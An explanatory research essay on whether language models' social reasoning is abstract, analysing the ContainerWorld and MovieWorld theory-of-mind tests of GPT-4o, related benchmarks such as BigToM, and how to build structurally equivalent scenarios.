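# Is language models' social reasoning abstract? Testing mental-state inference across equivalent scenarios

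## What would it mean for social reasoning to be abstract?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often answer questions about what a character in a story believes, wants or will do next. Researchers disagree about what produces those answers, and two short stories illustrate the disagreement. In the first, Jason is hungry and stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket at the far end of the room. He likes oranges, dislikes apples, and believes that the box holds only apples and the basket only oranges, so he will probably cross the room to the basket. In the second, Jason is at a film festival where one film starts in five minutes and another in ninety. He likes romances, dislikes action films, and believes that the early film is an action film and the late one a romance, so he will probably wait for the late one.

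Jason walks farther for fruit in one story and waits longer for a film in the other, both times because he believes the easier option offers only what he dislikes. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, used these two settings to test whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treats them as one problem. The objects, places, names and wording of a story are its surface content. Two stories are structurally equivalent when every belief, desire, state of the world and action in one has a counterpart in the other, so that the same reasoning gives corresponding answers. Social reasoning is abstract if it uses the same causal model of minds and behaviour in all such stories. The alternative is cue matching, or answering from words or story patterns that usually go with an answer, without working through anybody's mental states.

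The difference affects how far we can trust a model in social situations unlike those in its training text. Muchovej and colleagues argue that if a model bases all its answers on one understanding of minds, there is some reason to expect sensible answers in unfamiliar settings too. A model that matches cues could do just as well on every familiar test but go wrong wherever the usual cues are missing.

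### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Theory of mind is the capacity to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states. People use it constantly and mostly without noticing. In *Theory of Mind*, Wellman (2024) describes a woman searching expectantly through her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse. The term goes back to a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Developmental psychologists then asked the same question about children.

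Their standard test is the false-belief task. In Wellman's version, a child watches Jill put a toy in a drawer and leave. While Jill is away, someone moves the toy to a cupboard. The child is then asked where Jill will look when she comes back. Younger children consistently say the cupboard, where the toy really is, while older children say the drawer. Children all over the world make this switch, typically in the preschool years. The best-known variant, which has two dolls named Sally and Anne, comes from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), which used a puppet-play procedure devised by Wimmer and Perner to study autistic children.

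Jill's belief has to be false because, if she had watched the toy being moved, a child could answer correctly by naming the toy's location without thinking about Jill at all. When her belief is out of date, the toy is no longer where she thinks it is, so that answer would be wrong. Leslie (2000) notes of the Sally version that predicting where Sally will look also requires taking into account her desire for the marble. If she had lost interest in it, she would have no reason to look for it.

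### Minds as causes of behaviour

The idea that beliefs and desires jointly lead to action is central to the view that a theory of mind is a *theory*, in something like the scientific sense. On this view, unobservable mental states cause observable behaviour, and a few general principles connect the two. Philosophers call the simplest of these the practical syllogism. In the form that *The practical other* discusses, someone who wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about will take that action.

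This is too simple for Jason, who has two ways of getting something to eat. He also has to weigh what each would cost him. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people, from early childhood, assume that others do this weighing. On their account an observer takes each action open to a person to have a utility,

utility = expected reward − expected cost,

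and expects the person to choose the action with the highest utility, provided that it is positive. The word "expected" is where belief comes in, since Jason acts on what he thinks the basket holds. Working out what someone will do from what they believe and want is action prediction. Researchers also call it running the forward model.

The same model can run backwards. An observer who sees an action can ask which beliefs and desires would have been likely to produce it. This is mental-state inference, and its formal version uses Bayes' rule:

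P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state).

Suppose an observer knows that Jason believes the box holds apples and the basket oranges, but doesn't know which fruit he likes. The observer initially considers it equally likely that he likes only oranges, only apples, or both. Jason would cross the room with probability 0.9 if he liked only oranges, and with probability 0.05 in either of the other cases. If he crosses the room, the probability that he likes only oranges rises from 1/3 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.9. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning, and *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes it as a forward model of roughly rational action plus a Bayesian inversion of that model.

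Children consider how much effort each option takes when they make such inferences. In one of the experiments that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues review, five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children concluded that the puppet preferred crackers. If they had judged by its choices alone, they would have concluded that it liked both equally. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers better than cookies and a second puppet liked both the same. The crackers were on a high box, the cookies were on a low one, and both puppets took cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb. That puppet's choice was the only one that needed explaining, because it had taken the snack it liked less.

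Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe people's intuitive theory of how people act, and they accept that real decisions often depart from it. They think the theory probably extends beyond fruit on shelves to more abstract situations, though applying it there may be complicated, for example where cultural norms play a part.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* names simulation theory as the main rival to the view that people understand each other by means of a theory. According to simulation theory, people use their own minds as stand-ins for others' minds instead of consulting a theory about them. Tests of language models can probably leave this dispute open. Someone who imagined being in Jason's place should make the same prediction as someone who applied a theory, both at the festival and in the fruit room. Corresponding answers across the two stories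 would therefore not distinguish theory from simulation, but they would count against cue matching, which is the plausible alternative for a language model.

### Coherence, abstractness and consistency

If a theory of mind is a causal model, a test for one should look for signs of that model, and a high score on social questions is not obviously such a sign. Muchovej and colleagues name three such signs.

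Coherence means that the system combines costs, beliefs and desires systematically when it predicts actions. A system that used Jason's beliefs when he likes apples but ignored them when he likes oranges would be incoherent, however many questions it got right.

Social reasoning is abstract if it combines these factors in the same way when the superficial features of the situation change. The early film in the second story should be attractive for the same reason as the near box in the first.

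A system is consistent if its action predictions agree with its mental-state inferences. Suppose Jason goes to the later screening, believing that it is a romance, and a system infers that he likes action films. This inference looks mistaken, but it is consistent if the system also predicts that Jason will go to the later screening when told that he likes action films and believes the later film is a romance. A system that used a single causal model for both answers would make the same error in both.

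These properties can occur separately. A system might hold one causal model for food and rooms and a different one for films and schedules, and use each faithfully in both directions. It would be consistent within each setting and still not abstract. Muchovej and colleagues test consistency separately because they take this possibility of many narrow theories seriously. Conversely, it seems possible for action predictions to match perfectly across settings while mental-state inferences come from an unrelated process.

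A model of minds could have all three properties without being the one humans use, or even being correct. For example, a system that assumes everybody always knows the facts would predict Jason's choice from what the box really contains and, in the festival story, from what the films really are. Its answers would be wrong whenever Jason was mistaken, but they would be wrong in the same way in both stories and would follow from one set of principles. Muchovej and colleagues point out that theories of mind differ between children and adults, between humans and other primates, and to some extent across cultures. A language model could have its own theory of mind, which a comparison with adult human answers would miss.

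In practice, only two of their three tests allow for a theory unlike the human one. The tests of abstractness and consistency compare the language model's answers with its own answers elsewhere. The test of coherence compares its predictions with those of a rule-based model of human reasoning, and with those of simpler versions that leave out beliefs, desires or costs. A system with a coherent theory very different from ours could therefore do badly on the coherence test.

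### A general theory and the models built from it

Not everything a reasoner knows about the fruit room should carry over to the film festival, where knowing about baskets is no use. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) draws the most exact line so far between what should carry over and what shouldn't. It distinguishes a general theory of mind, θ, from the situation-specific models μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on that a reasoner builds by applying it. The paper compares this to physics, where a free-body diagram represents the forces on one object in one arrangement but is not itself Newtonian mechanics. In the same way, each computational model that psychologists have built so far describes one task. A well-known one, about a hungry graduate student looking for a food truck, mixes code for belief and rational choice with code for walking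 distances and brick walls.

Chandra and colleagues propose that θ is best thought of as a small programming language. Their example is memo, whose basic vocabulary includes "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses". Each program written in memo is a μ. In one program, Ali picks a bar after work, and he is more likely to choose a bar the better and closer it is. In another, Zoe looks for Ali without knowing which bar he chose, so the program contains a smaller program that represents how she thinks he chooses. Programs can differ in the number of people and the depth of nesting, but they are all written in the same fixed language.

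The theory of mind in memo lies mostly in the models it rules out. If a programmer writes that Zoe goes to the bar where Ali is, although she is uncertain where that is, memo returns an error instead of running the program, because Zoe would have to be clairvoyant. WebPPL, a general language for probabilistic models, runs a comparable program and gives a near-100% chance that the two meet. Both languages can express sensible models of Zoe, but only memo excludes senseless ones, and this is the sense in which Chandra and colleagues say it contains a theory of mind.

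They want θ to contain "only theory-of-mind, no more, no less", so facts about the world have to come from outside. A memo programmer supplies the map, the walls and the prices, much as someone using a database language supplies the facts about apartments and bedrooms that the language lacks. In Jason's case, θ includes the principles that people act on their beliefs and weigh what they want against what it takes to get it, and these should carry over from one story to the other. World knowledge includes the facts that fifty steps take some effort and that two long films starting 85 minutes apart overlap, so nobody can watch both in full. A reasoner with a good θ could still fail on the festival story because it doesn't know that the films overlap, or because it knows this but builds the wrong μ from it. A mismatch between the two stories is therefore evidence against a shared theory, but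 not proof that one is absent.

The same framework makes the idea of a different theory of mind precise. Chandra and colleagues describe a reduced language, memo-junior, which keeps "knows" but drops "thinks" and "observes". An adult who learns that a candy box holds a pencil expects a friend who has seen only the closed box to guess candy. Memo-junior cannot represent the friend's mistaken belief, and the nearest program it allows predicts that the friend will guess pencil, as three-year-olds also tend to do. Memo-junior still applies to any number of situations, so it is an abstract theory of mind, though an incomplete one.

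Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, reach a similar division from a different starting point. They describe a single mechanism, not tied to any social domain, that builds a small "local" model for each occasion, checks it against what the other person does, and keeps or rejects it. The mechanism deals with how beliefs form. For example, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn and concludes that it holds chocolate. If a trusted friend has already told Sam to ignore the label, Sam concludes that it holds popcorn, which the mechanism infers by tracking what Sam heard, in what order and from whom. Gurney and Marsella leave predicting what Sam will then do to other processes, whereas Chandra and colleagues put choice at the centre of their language. There is therefore no agreed list yet of what θ contains, but in both proposals something general persists and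 the reasoner builds something specific for each occasion.

### The same answers or the same computation

Saying that a language model has a theory in this sense is a claim about how it produces its answers, but tests mostly show only the answers. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think that much of the disagreement over whether language models "have" theory of mind comes from confusing these two things. Some researchers mean that a model gives the same answers as people, while others mean that it infers mental states from actions using the same computation as people. An even stricter claim is that this computation is theory-like, meaning that it runs a causal model in reverse.

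Hu and colleagues use multiplication as an illustration. A program can answer multiplication problems by looking them up in a large table of stored products. Each time somebody finds a missing problem, the program's owner can add a row, and the score goes up without the program having learned to multiply. Hu and colleagues concede that people sometimes use lookup tables too, so humans don't always meet this standard either. Their other example is the mirror test, in which an animal gets credit for recognising itself if it sees a red dot on its forehead in a mirror and touches its own forehead. An engineer could build a robot that passes by following a single rule, to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. This wouldn't show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for animals.

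Something similar can happen with false beliefs. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. Just because forks and kitchens often appear together in text, a language model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen, without inferring what she believes.

Hu and colleagues favour studying computations, and the case for that seems strong where generalisation is the issue, because a stored answer doesn't help with a new problem. They compare a model's computation with the human one. Testing for abstractness adds a slightly different comparison, between the model's computation in one setting and its computation in another, as with the fruit and film stories. This is practical because it doesn't require knowing how humans do it. But the evidence is still behavioural, and whether we can infer anything about computation from it depends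 on how well the test is built.

### Why one kind of test is not enough

An invariance test changes the surface of a problem but keeps its structure, so the answer should stay the same or change only to its counterpart in the new scenario. Moving Jason from the fruit room to the festival is an invariance test. A sensitivity test changes the structure and leaves most of the surface alone, so the answer should change. One example keeps the fruit room scenario word for word, except that Jason now believes the box holds oranges.

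A system can easily be invariant without reasoning about mental states. One of the simplified rules that Muchovej and colleagues use for comparison depends only on cost, so it always predicts the near box in the fruit room and the early film at the festival. It is perfectly invariant, but it ignores what Jason believes and wants. Its predictions would still match those of the full model of human reasoning on 85% of the fruit problems, because crossing the room is worth it only when Jason thinks the near box holds nothing but the fruit he dislikes.

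Sensitivity alone can also mislead. Suppose a system switches its answer whenever the wording of the story changes. If there are only two options and its first answer was right, it will answer every structurally altered story correctly. But it would also switch, wrongly, if only the color of the box changed.

The remedy is to measure invariance and sensitivity separately. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that score how well a caption fits a picture. Its invariance error is the average absolute change in score when a paraphrase replaces the caption. Its sensitivity measure is the average drop in score when an edit makes the caption false, say by changing an object, a colour or a number. A third measure is how often the true caption scores higher than the false one, with 0.5 as the level of chance. A system that gave every caption the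 same score would have a perfect invariance error of zero, but its sensitivity of zero would reveal the failure. A system whose scores varied at random would have a large invariance error and would rank the true caption first about half the time.

A system that does well on both kinds of test might still be using two separate rules, one for food and one for films, that happen to agree. Success in more settings makes this less plausible, especially in settings nobody could have prepared for, because each would need its own rule. Behavioural tests can therefore make a single shared model the best explanation, but they can't fully rule out a large enough collection of local models. The other way to distinguish between these explanations is to look inside the system.

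### Two senses of "abstract"

So far, "abstract" has meant independent of a story's content. Some researchers also require the reasoning to be specific to minds but still apply across social settings. These two requirements are easy to confuse, and a classic control task shows how they differ.

In 1990 Debbie Zaitchik devised a false-photograph story, which The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes as a control for the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a ball in a basket and takes a Polaroid of it. Anne then moves the ball to a box, and the child predicts, before seeing the picture, where the ball will be in it. As in the false-belief task, the world changes and a representation of it does not, but here the representation is a photograph rather than a belief. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026)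 extends the idea to Python code. One Python instruction makes a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes. Another gives the same list a second name, so any change shows up under both names. The copy corresponds to the absent Sally, and the second name to a Sally who stayed and watched.

A system might handle Sally, the photograph and the list with one general procedure for noticing that a representation is out of date. Sahin and colleagues report evidence of something like this in the models they examined. Such a procedure would be almost entirely independent of content, but it would not be specific to minds. Memo's vocabulary, by contrast, applies to bars, food trucks and festivals alike but consists of words for what agents know, want and choose.

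Which sense matters depends on the question. Independence from content seems to matter most for predicting whether a model will cope with an unfamiliar social situation, and it would hardly matter if the same machinery also handled photographs. Specificity is more important for the claim that a model has a theory *of mind*, partly because of the human evidence. Brain-imaging studies that Sahin and colleagues cite have found that the right temporoparietal junction responds considerably more to false beliefs than to false photographs, although some researchers dispute how to interpret this.

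A detector of outdated representations might also register that Jason's belief about the box differs from what is inside, but it could not determine whether oranges are worth fifty steps to him, or a romance an hour and a half of waiting. That requires reasoning about what he wants and how much effort or time it takes to get it. The false-belief task barely tests either, because Sally always wants her marble and both hiding places are within easy reach. Comparing the fruit room with the festival tests both. But both stories are about a person making a choice, so even perfect agreement between a model's answers to them would not show whether its reasoning is specific to minds. Only a third problem with the same structure and no people in it could help answer that.

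## How can two stories pose the same problem in different words?

Comparing a model's answers about the fruit room with its answers about the film festival is informative only if the two stories pose the same problem. If they differ in a way that matters, a model could answer them differently and be right both times. Muchovej and colleagues, who call the settings ContainerWorld and MovieWorld, had three requirements for the festival. Each combination of beliefs, desires and facts in the fruit room needed exactly one counterpart at the festival. The festival had to allow the same questions about what the character will do, what he believes and what he wants. It also had to involve a different kind of cost, so that a model couldn't succeed in both worlds by relying on superficial features.

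### Two worlds and 243 prompts

In ContainerWorld, the box is within the man's reach and the basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside either, and he likes at least one of the two fruits.

In MovieWorld, the screenings start in 5 and 90 minutes. Each film lasts 120 minutes and is an action film, a romance or an action-romance, and the man likes at least one of the two genres. The festival is abroad, and he speaks too little of the local language to hold a conversation, which is presumably why he can't ask somebody what is on.

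| | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | What he thinks the box and the basket hold | What he thinks the early and late films are | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Desires | Likes apples, oranges or both | Likes action, romance or both | 3 |
| States | What the box and the basket really hold | What the early and late films really are | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Actions | Box or basket | Early or late screening | 2 |
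| Costs | Arm's reach or about 50 steps | A wait of 5 or 90 minutes | Never vary |

Apples in one story correspond to action movies in the other, oranges to romance movies, the box to the early screening, and the basket to the late screening. Each story has nine sets of beliefs, three sets of desires and nine states, which give 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 combinations. GPT-4o received an action-prediction prompt for every combination in both stories.

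A program assembles the prompts from fixed sentences with a few blanks. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and shorter account of the project, includes the full templates, which name the man in the fruit room John and the festival-goer Alex. Each prompt gives some background, then the character's beliefs, his desires and the true state of the world, and ends with a question about what he will do.

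The true state shouldn't affect the prediction, because the man doesn't know it. The 243 prompts are therefore 27 problems about beliefs and desires, each repeated with nine different sets of facts. His beliefs match the facts exactly in only 27 of the 243 prompts, so a model that predicts as if everybody knew the truth could be wrong on many of the others.

Muchovej and colleagues record the probability GPT-4o assigns to each possible answer, such as "box" or "basket", and not only which answer it prefers. Each world yields 243 probabilities, and each should match its counterpart in the other worlds if the model treats the worlds alike. The researchers also use the same sentences to test mental-state inference, with prompts that report what the man did and omit whatever the model has to infer. Each world has 54 prompts about his beliefs, 162 about his desires and 18 about both together.

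### What the human-like rule predicts

For action prediction, the main standard of comparison is a rule called HumanToM, which predicts the option with the higher utility, as in the naïve utility calculus. Suppose that a fruit Jason likes adds 10 to an option's utility, a fruit he dislikes adds nothing, reaching for the box subtracts nothing and crossing the room subtracts 4. The exact numbers don't matter as long as a liked fruit adds more than the walk subtracts. If Jason likes only oranges and thinks the box holds apples and the basket oranges, the box has a utility of 0 − 0 = 0 and the basket has a utility of 10 − 4 = 6, so he crosses the room. If he thinks the box holds both fruits, its utility is 10, because he can take an orange from it, so he stays where he is.

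For a Jason who likes only oranges, the rule makes these nine predictions:

| He thinks the box holds | Basket: apples | Basket: oranges | Basket: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Box | Basket | Basket |
| Oranges | Box | Box | Box |
| Both | Box | Box | Box |

If Jason likes only apples, the table is the mirror image, and he again crosses in two cases. If he likes both fruits, he has no reason to cross. The rule therefore predicts the basket in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, and the box in the other 23. Muchovej and colleagues don't report this count, but 23/27 is 85.2%, which fits their figure of 85%.

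In two of those 23 combinations, Jason thinks both containers hold only the fruit he dislikes. A real person might take nothing, but the prompt allows only two answers, so the rule selects the one that costs less.

Muchovej and colleagues also compare GPT-4o with five simpler rules, each of which ignores one or two of the three ingredients. One of them, BeliefDesire, ignores costs. It still predicts that Jason will cross the room in the same 4 combinations, and that he will stay at the box in the 4 where only the box seems to hold something he likes. In the remaining 19, the two containers look equally good to him, so the rule makes no prediction. These ties probably explain why Muchovej and colleagues found less than 30% agreement between this rule and GPT-4o in both worlds. If ties count as misses, the rule can match anyone's answers on at most 8 of the 27 problems, or 29.6%.

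So in these worlds, effort only breaks ties. Jason never has to decide whether a slightly better fruit justifies a long walk, because the distance is always 50 steps and a fruit he likes is always worth the walk. A model could match HumanToM perfectly without being able to weigh a lot of effort against a small reward.

A rule that combined beliefs with costs but ignored desires would treat every fruit as equally good, so it would always predict the box, just like the cost-only rule. Muchovej and colleagues leave out rules that duplicate others, which is presumably why this one isn't among the five. Beliefs alone, or desires alone, give Jason no reason to choose one container over the other.

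DesireCost, the rule that keeps desires and costs but drops beliefs, is harder to reconstruct. If it used no information about where the fruit was, it would always choose the box, just like the cost rule, but the two get different scores. It may use the containers' actual contents, in which case it would model someone who assumes that everybody knows the facts.

### Few of the problems are informative

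The rule "always choose the nearer option" gives the right answer in 23 of the 27 combinations, so only the other 4 can distinguish it from human-like reasoning. Each combination has nine sets of facts, so these 4 account for 36 of the 243 prompts.

Standard checks for shortcuts can miss an imbalance like this. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) audit theory-of-mind datasets by asking a language model to propose crude rules, such as "name the last container mentioned", and then testing each rule on fresh questions. They treat a rule as a plausible shortcut if it beats a baseline by at least 20 percentage points. The baseline is the accuracy of random guessing or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. In ContainerWorld, always giving the most common answer would be right 85% of the time, so even a perfectly accurate rule would beat the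 baseline by only 15 points, and the audit would find no shortcut.

Scoring the existing prompts in two groups would partly solve this problem. In 8 of the 27 combinations, Jason believes that exactly one container holds a fruit he likes. That container is the box in 4 of them and the basket in the other 4, so always choosing the box would be right only half the time. A separate score for the 72 prompts that use these combinations would show whether a model combines beliefs with desires. The other 19 combinations, where Jason has no preference between the contents, could then test whether the model takes cost into account.

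### Where the two stories come apart

Muchovej and colleagues describe the festival as logically equivalent to the fruit room, and their comparison rules make exactly corresponding predictions in the two worlds. GPT-4o matched the human-like rule less well at the festival. We should check whether a sensible person would give corresponding answers in both worlds before treating the difference as a failure of the model.

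The most obvious difference between the stories is deliberate. Getting the far option takes effort in the fruit room and time at the festival, and Muchovej and colleagues think this change probably explains the weaker match. The change is a fair test of abstractness, because a general theory of how people act should treat walking and waiting as two forms of the same thing. But the amounts also differ. Fifty steps take less than a minute, whereas the later film means an extra 85 minutes of waiting. Someone could reasonably think that Jason would cross a room for an orange but wouldn't wait an hour and a half for a romance. This affects exactly the 4 combinations in which the far option is supposed to be right. Muchovej and colleagues use HumanToM to represent human judgment here and report no answers from people who read the two stories, so we don't know whether people find the walk and the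 wait equally worthwhile.

The mixed option is a less obvious problem. Jason can take an orange from a basket of apples and oranges and ignore the apples, but someone who dislikes romance has to sit through the romantic parts of an action-romance. Suppose Alex likes only action films, and believes that the early film is an action-romance and the late one is pure action. In the corresponding fruit story, he would be happy with an apple from the mixed box, but at the festival he might well prefer to wait for the late film.

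Suppose a liked genre is worth 1, a disliked genre is worth −1, a mixed film is worth the average of the two, and the longer wait subtracts less than 1. The late screening is then the better choice in 6 of the 27 combinations instead of 4. A model that reasoned this way would give answers that don't correspond in 18 of the 243 prompts, and the comparison would count all 18 against it.

The choices also differ in how final they are. In the published version, the question is which container Jason would open. He can open the box beside him with almost no effort and still walk to the basket if he finds only apples. It might even be wise to check, since his beliefs could be wrong. At the festival, he can't watch all of the early film and still be in time for the late one. The earlier version avoids this difficulty because the question is which container John would take fruit from, and the story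 states that he wants a single piece.

However, the festival version words its question differently, in a way that can change the answer. Muchovej and colleagues ask "Which container would John take fruit from?" in the fruit room, but "Which screening should Alex go to?" at the festival. "Would" calls for a prediction, while "should" can call for advice, and good advice depends on the facts. Suppose Alex likes only romances and believes that the early film is an action film and the late one a romance, when the reverse is true. He would go to the late screening, but he should go to the early one, and the prompt contains enough information to advise him correctly.

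If a model takes "should" in this sense, the best answer differs from the correct prediction in 56 of the 243 prompts, or 23%. These include 28 of the 36 prompts in which the late screening is the correct prediction, so the change of one word has the most influence where the test is most informative. But in both worlds, each prompt starts with general instructions to give the action that the observed person "would take", and "should" can also mean what makes sense given Alex's beliefs, so a model could easily read the question as intended.

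It is unclear whether the difference remains in the published study, because that paper quotes only the fruit question, "Which container would Jason open?", and refers readers to an online repository for the complete prompts.

### What a stricter pair would control

The simplest improvement is to ask the same question, with the same verb, in both stories. The mixed option also needs to work the same way. One could replace the festival's single films with two cinemas, one next door and one across town, each showing action, romance or both on separate screens. Someone who dislikes romance could then choose the action film at a nearer cinema showing both, just as Jason can take an orange from a mixed box.

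This version would also keep distance as the cost, so that only one thing changes at a time. Muchovej and colleagues change the goods and the kind of cost together, so a mismatch could come from either. Crossing the two changes would give four stories: fruit at two distances, fruit after two waits, films at two distances, and films after two waits. If a model's answers stayed the same when films replaced fruit but changed when waiting replaced distance, the difficulty would lie with time rather than the unfamiliar setting.

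The walk in one story also needs to be as off-putting as the wait in the other. Researchers could ask people how often they would accept various walks and waits, then pair those accepted equally often. They could also include walks too long to be worth the reward, so that the model has to weigh distance against reward instead of using distance only to break ties.

Some features are irrelevant to the problem but could still influence a model. The cheap option always comes first in both worlds, and the answers are nouns in one and numbers in the other. Swapping the order in half the prompts and using neutral labels such as A and B would control for both. The festival prompt also mentions Alex's poor grasp of the language. This keeps him from learning the genres, as the lids do in the fruit room, but it could lead a model to factor in which kind of film is easier to follow with little dialogue.

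*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) describes StorySim, a program that generates stories about who saw whom go where, using either plain templates or more natural paraphrases. Most of the paper's experiments use the plain sentences, so that errors reflect a failure to track what the characters know and not a failure to understand the text. StorySim also produces a version in which inanimate objects replace the people and somebody outside the story moves them. This version tests the more general ability to keep track of events, but the comparison is imperfect because the wording suggests that an unnamed force is moving the objects.

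Even with all these controls, a model could fail because it lacks world knowledge. Separate questions can detect this. For example, before asking which screening Alex will attend, researchers can ask whether a person could watch both films in full.

### Letting a language model write the stories

ContainerWorld and MovieWorld match value by value, but they are only two settings, and writing hundreds of such worlds by hand would take a long time. Researchers have therefore asked language models to write matched stories.

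*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to build a test called BigToM. The test starts from a causal template, a diagram in which what a person sees leads to beliefs, and beliefs and desires lead to actions. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each variable in the diagram. In one story, a barista called Noor wants to make a latte with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The next sentence has two versions, one in which Noor sees the swap and one in which she doesn't. GPT-4 also wrote that she would fetch more oat milk if she saw the swap and use the milk in the pitcher if she didn't.

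Gandhi and colleagues then built different problems by choosing which sentences to include. If the story includes what Noor saw, the question can be what she believes or what she will do. If it describes what she did, the question can be what she believes. They combined 200 filled templates with 25 such conditions to get 5,000 test items. In some conditions, a random event replaces the swap. For example, a musician starts playing while Noor works, and nothing happens to the milk.

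With this method, replacing "sees" with "does not see" in Noor's story gives a sensitivity test, and moving from Noor to a different story in the same condition gives an invariance test. Gandhi and colleagues count a false-belief item as solved only if the model also solves the version in which the character sees the change. Otherwise a model that ignored the swap would get credit for inferring that Noor did not know about it.

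The template fixes the order of events and who sees what, but not how much effort or money an action takes. Fetching another carton of oat milk is little trouble for Noor, but the corresponding action in another story could be exhausting or expensive. The template also leaves open how strongly the character wants something and how likely someone in that position would be to notice the change. That likelihood matters when the reader has to infer a belief from an action. People answered only 72% of the false-belief items of this type correctly, which Gandhi and colleagues attribute to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the character had learned the truth.

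Stories can also depart from the template. In an example from Gandhi and colleagues, a pearl diver called Mei believes that an oyster contains a pearl. While she isn't looking, an octopus opens it and reveals that it is empty. The octopus takes the place of Noor's coworker but doesn't change what the oyster contains. Mei's belief was therefore false from the start, while Noor's was true at first. The right answer follows the character's belief in both cases, but a system that answered with the original state of the world would be right about Noor and wrong about Mei, so the two stories are not quite the same problem.

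Gandhi and colleagues checked their material. Two of them rated 100 of the templates, and one found that 92% followed the intended structure while the other found 96%. Participants rated the items at least as highly as ones that researchers had written by hand. About 3% of the stories contained common-sense errors. The sentences also tended to resemble one another, and Gandhi and colleagues warn that a language model may produce too many situations of certain types. This last problem matters particularly for studying abstractness, because a model asked to invent settings will probably choose ones that are common in its training text, where cue matching works best.

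A looser method is to rewrite existing stories. Zhong and colleagues took household stories from an existing test, OpenToM, and had GPT-5 move them to a hospital, a museum, and an airport or aeroplane cabin while preserving their "underlying ToM logic". They used the new stories to test whether training on the household ones would carry over to other settings. A rewrite can keep many details that a template would lose, such as the characters' tastes and the way one of them hides an object from the other. It also keeps the plot of a particular story, not just a general pattern, so each new story has an obvious counterpart.

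But the method doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same. Zhong and colleagues change the setting because opening a fridge may suggest hunger at home, while in a hospital it may have to do with stored medicine. If so, the same action supports a different inference about the character's mental state in the new setting, and a model that kept its old answer would be wrong. The problem is probably small for questions about where a character thinks an object is, but it is more serious for OpenToM's questions about attitudes. A man whose brother puts his bananas out of reach may be annoyed, but a patient might not mind a nurse doing the same before an operation.

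Zhong and colleagues report scores on the rewritten stories but no check that the right answers stayed the same. Their separate sensitivity test suggests that such a check is needed. In that test, GPT-5 made small edits meant to reverse the right answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike", and then validated its own edits. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the mistakes their best-trained model still made came from edits that had left the right answer unclear.

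With either method, researchers could check whether two stories pose the same problem by having people answer both without knowing which answers should correspond. They would then keep only the pairs for which people's answers do correspond. This would also remove pairs like the action-romance and the mixed box, if people treat them differently.

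## Do a model's answers carry over from one story to its equivalent?

GPT-4o's answers carried over only partly from one story to its equivalent, and much better for some questions than for others. Muchovej and colleagues tested the May 2024 version in November 2024, when it was widely seen as the most advanced model available. It is now an old model, so their results don't show what language models can do today.

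Muchovej and colleagues recorded the probabilities that a language model calculates for the next token (a word or part of a word) before it picks one. These give more information than the answer alone, because a model can write the same word whether it gave that word a probability of 51% or 99%.

### Agreement with the human-like rule

In ContainerWorld, GPT-4o agreed with HumanToM, the rule that combines beliefs, desires and costs, on 87% of the 243 action prompts. It agreed with the rule that always picks the near option on 74%, and with DesireCost, which ignores beliefs, on 66%, according to the figures in a 2025 manuscript by Muchovej and colleagues. They conclude that GPT-4o may have a coherent theory of mind, because HumanToM fits best and GPT-4o sometimes correctly predicts that Jason will cross the room.

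HumanToM was also the best match in MovieWorld, but at only 60%. DesireCost came second with 49% and the always-near rule third with 45%. Muchovej and colleagues take this order as a sign that GPT-4o was using something more complex than cost but less complex than beliefs. That seems a lot to infer from a gap of nine prompts, especially since the always-near rule scores lower whenever GPT-4o picks the late film, whatever the reason.

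We can also use the percentages to work out where GPT-4o went wrong, which the paper doesn't report. HumanToM predicts the near option on 207 prompts and the far option on 36. Let *n* be the number of the 207 on which GPT-4o agreed with HumanToM, and *f* the number of the 36. In ContainerWorld, GPT-4o agreed with HumanToM on 212 prompts, so *n* + *f* = 212. It agreed with the always-near rule on 180, so *n* + (36 − *f*) = 180. Therefore *n* = 178 and *f* = 34. BeliefDesire makes a prediction only when exactly one option appeals to the character, so we can use its score to divide the 207 further. The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with HumanToM, with the MovieWorld figures worked out the same way.

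| What the character believes | Prompts | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the far or late option has something he likes | 36 | 34 | 36 |
| Only the near or early option does | 36 | 34 | 25 |
| The two options appeal to him equally | 171 | 144 | 85 |
| Total | 243 | 212 | 146 |

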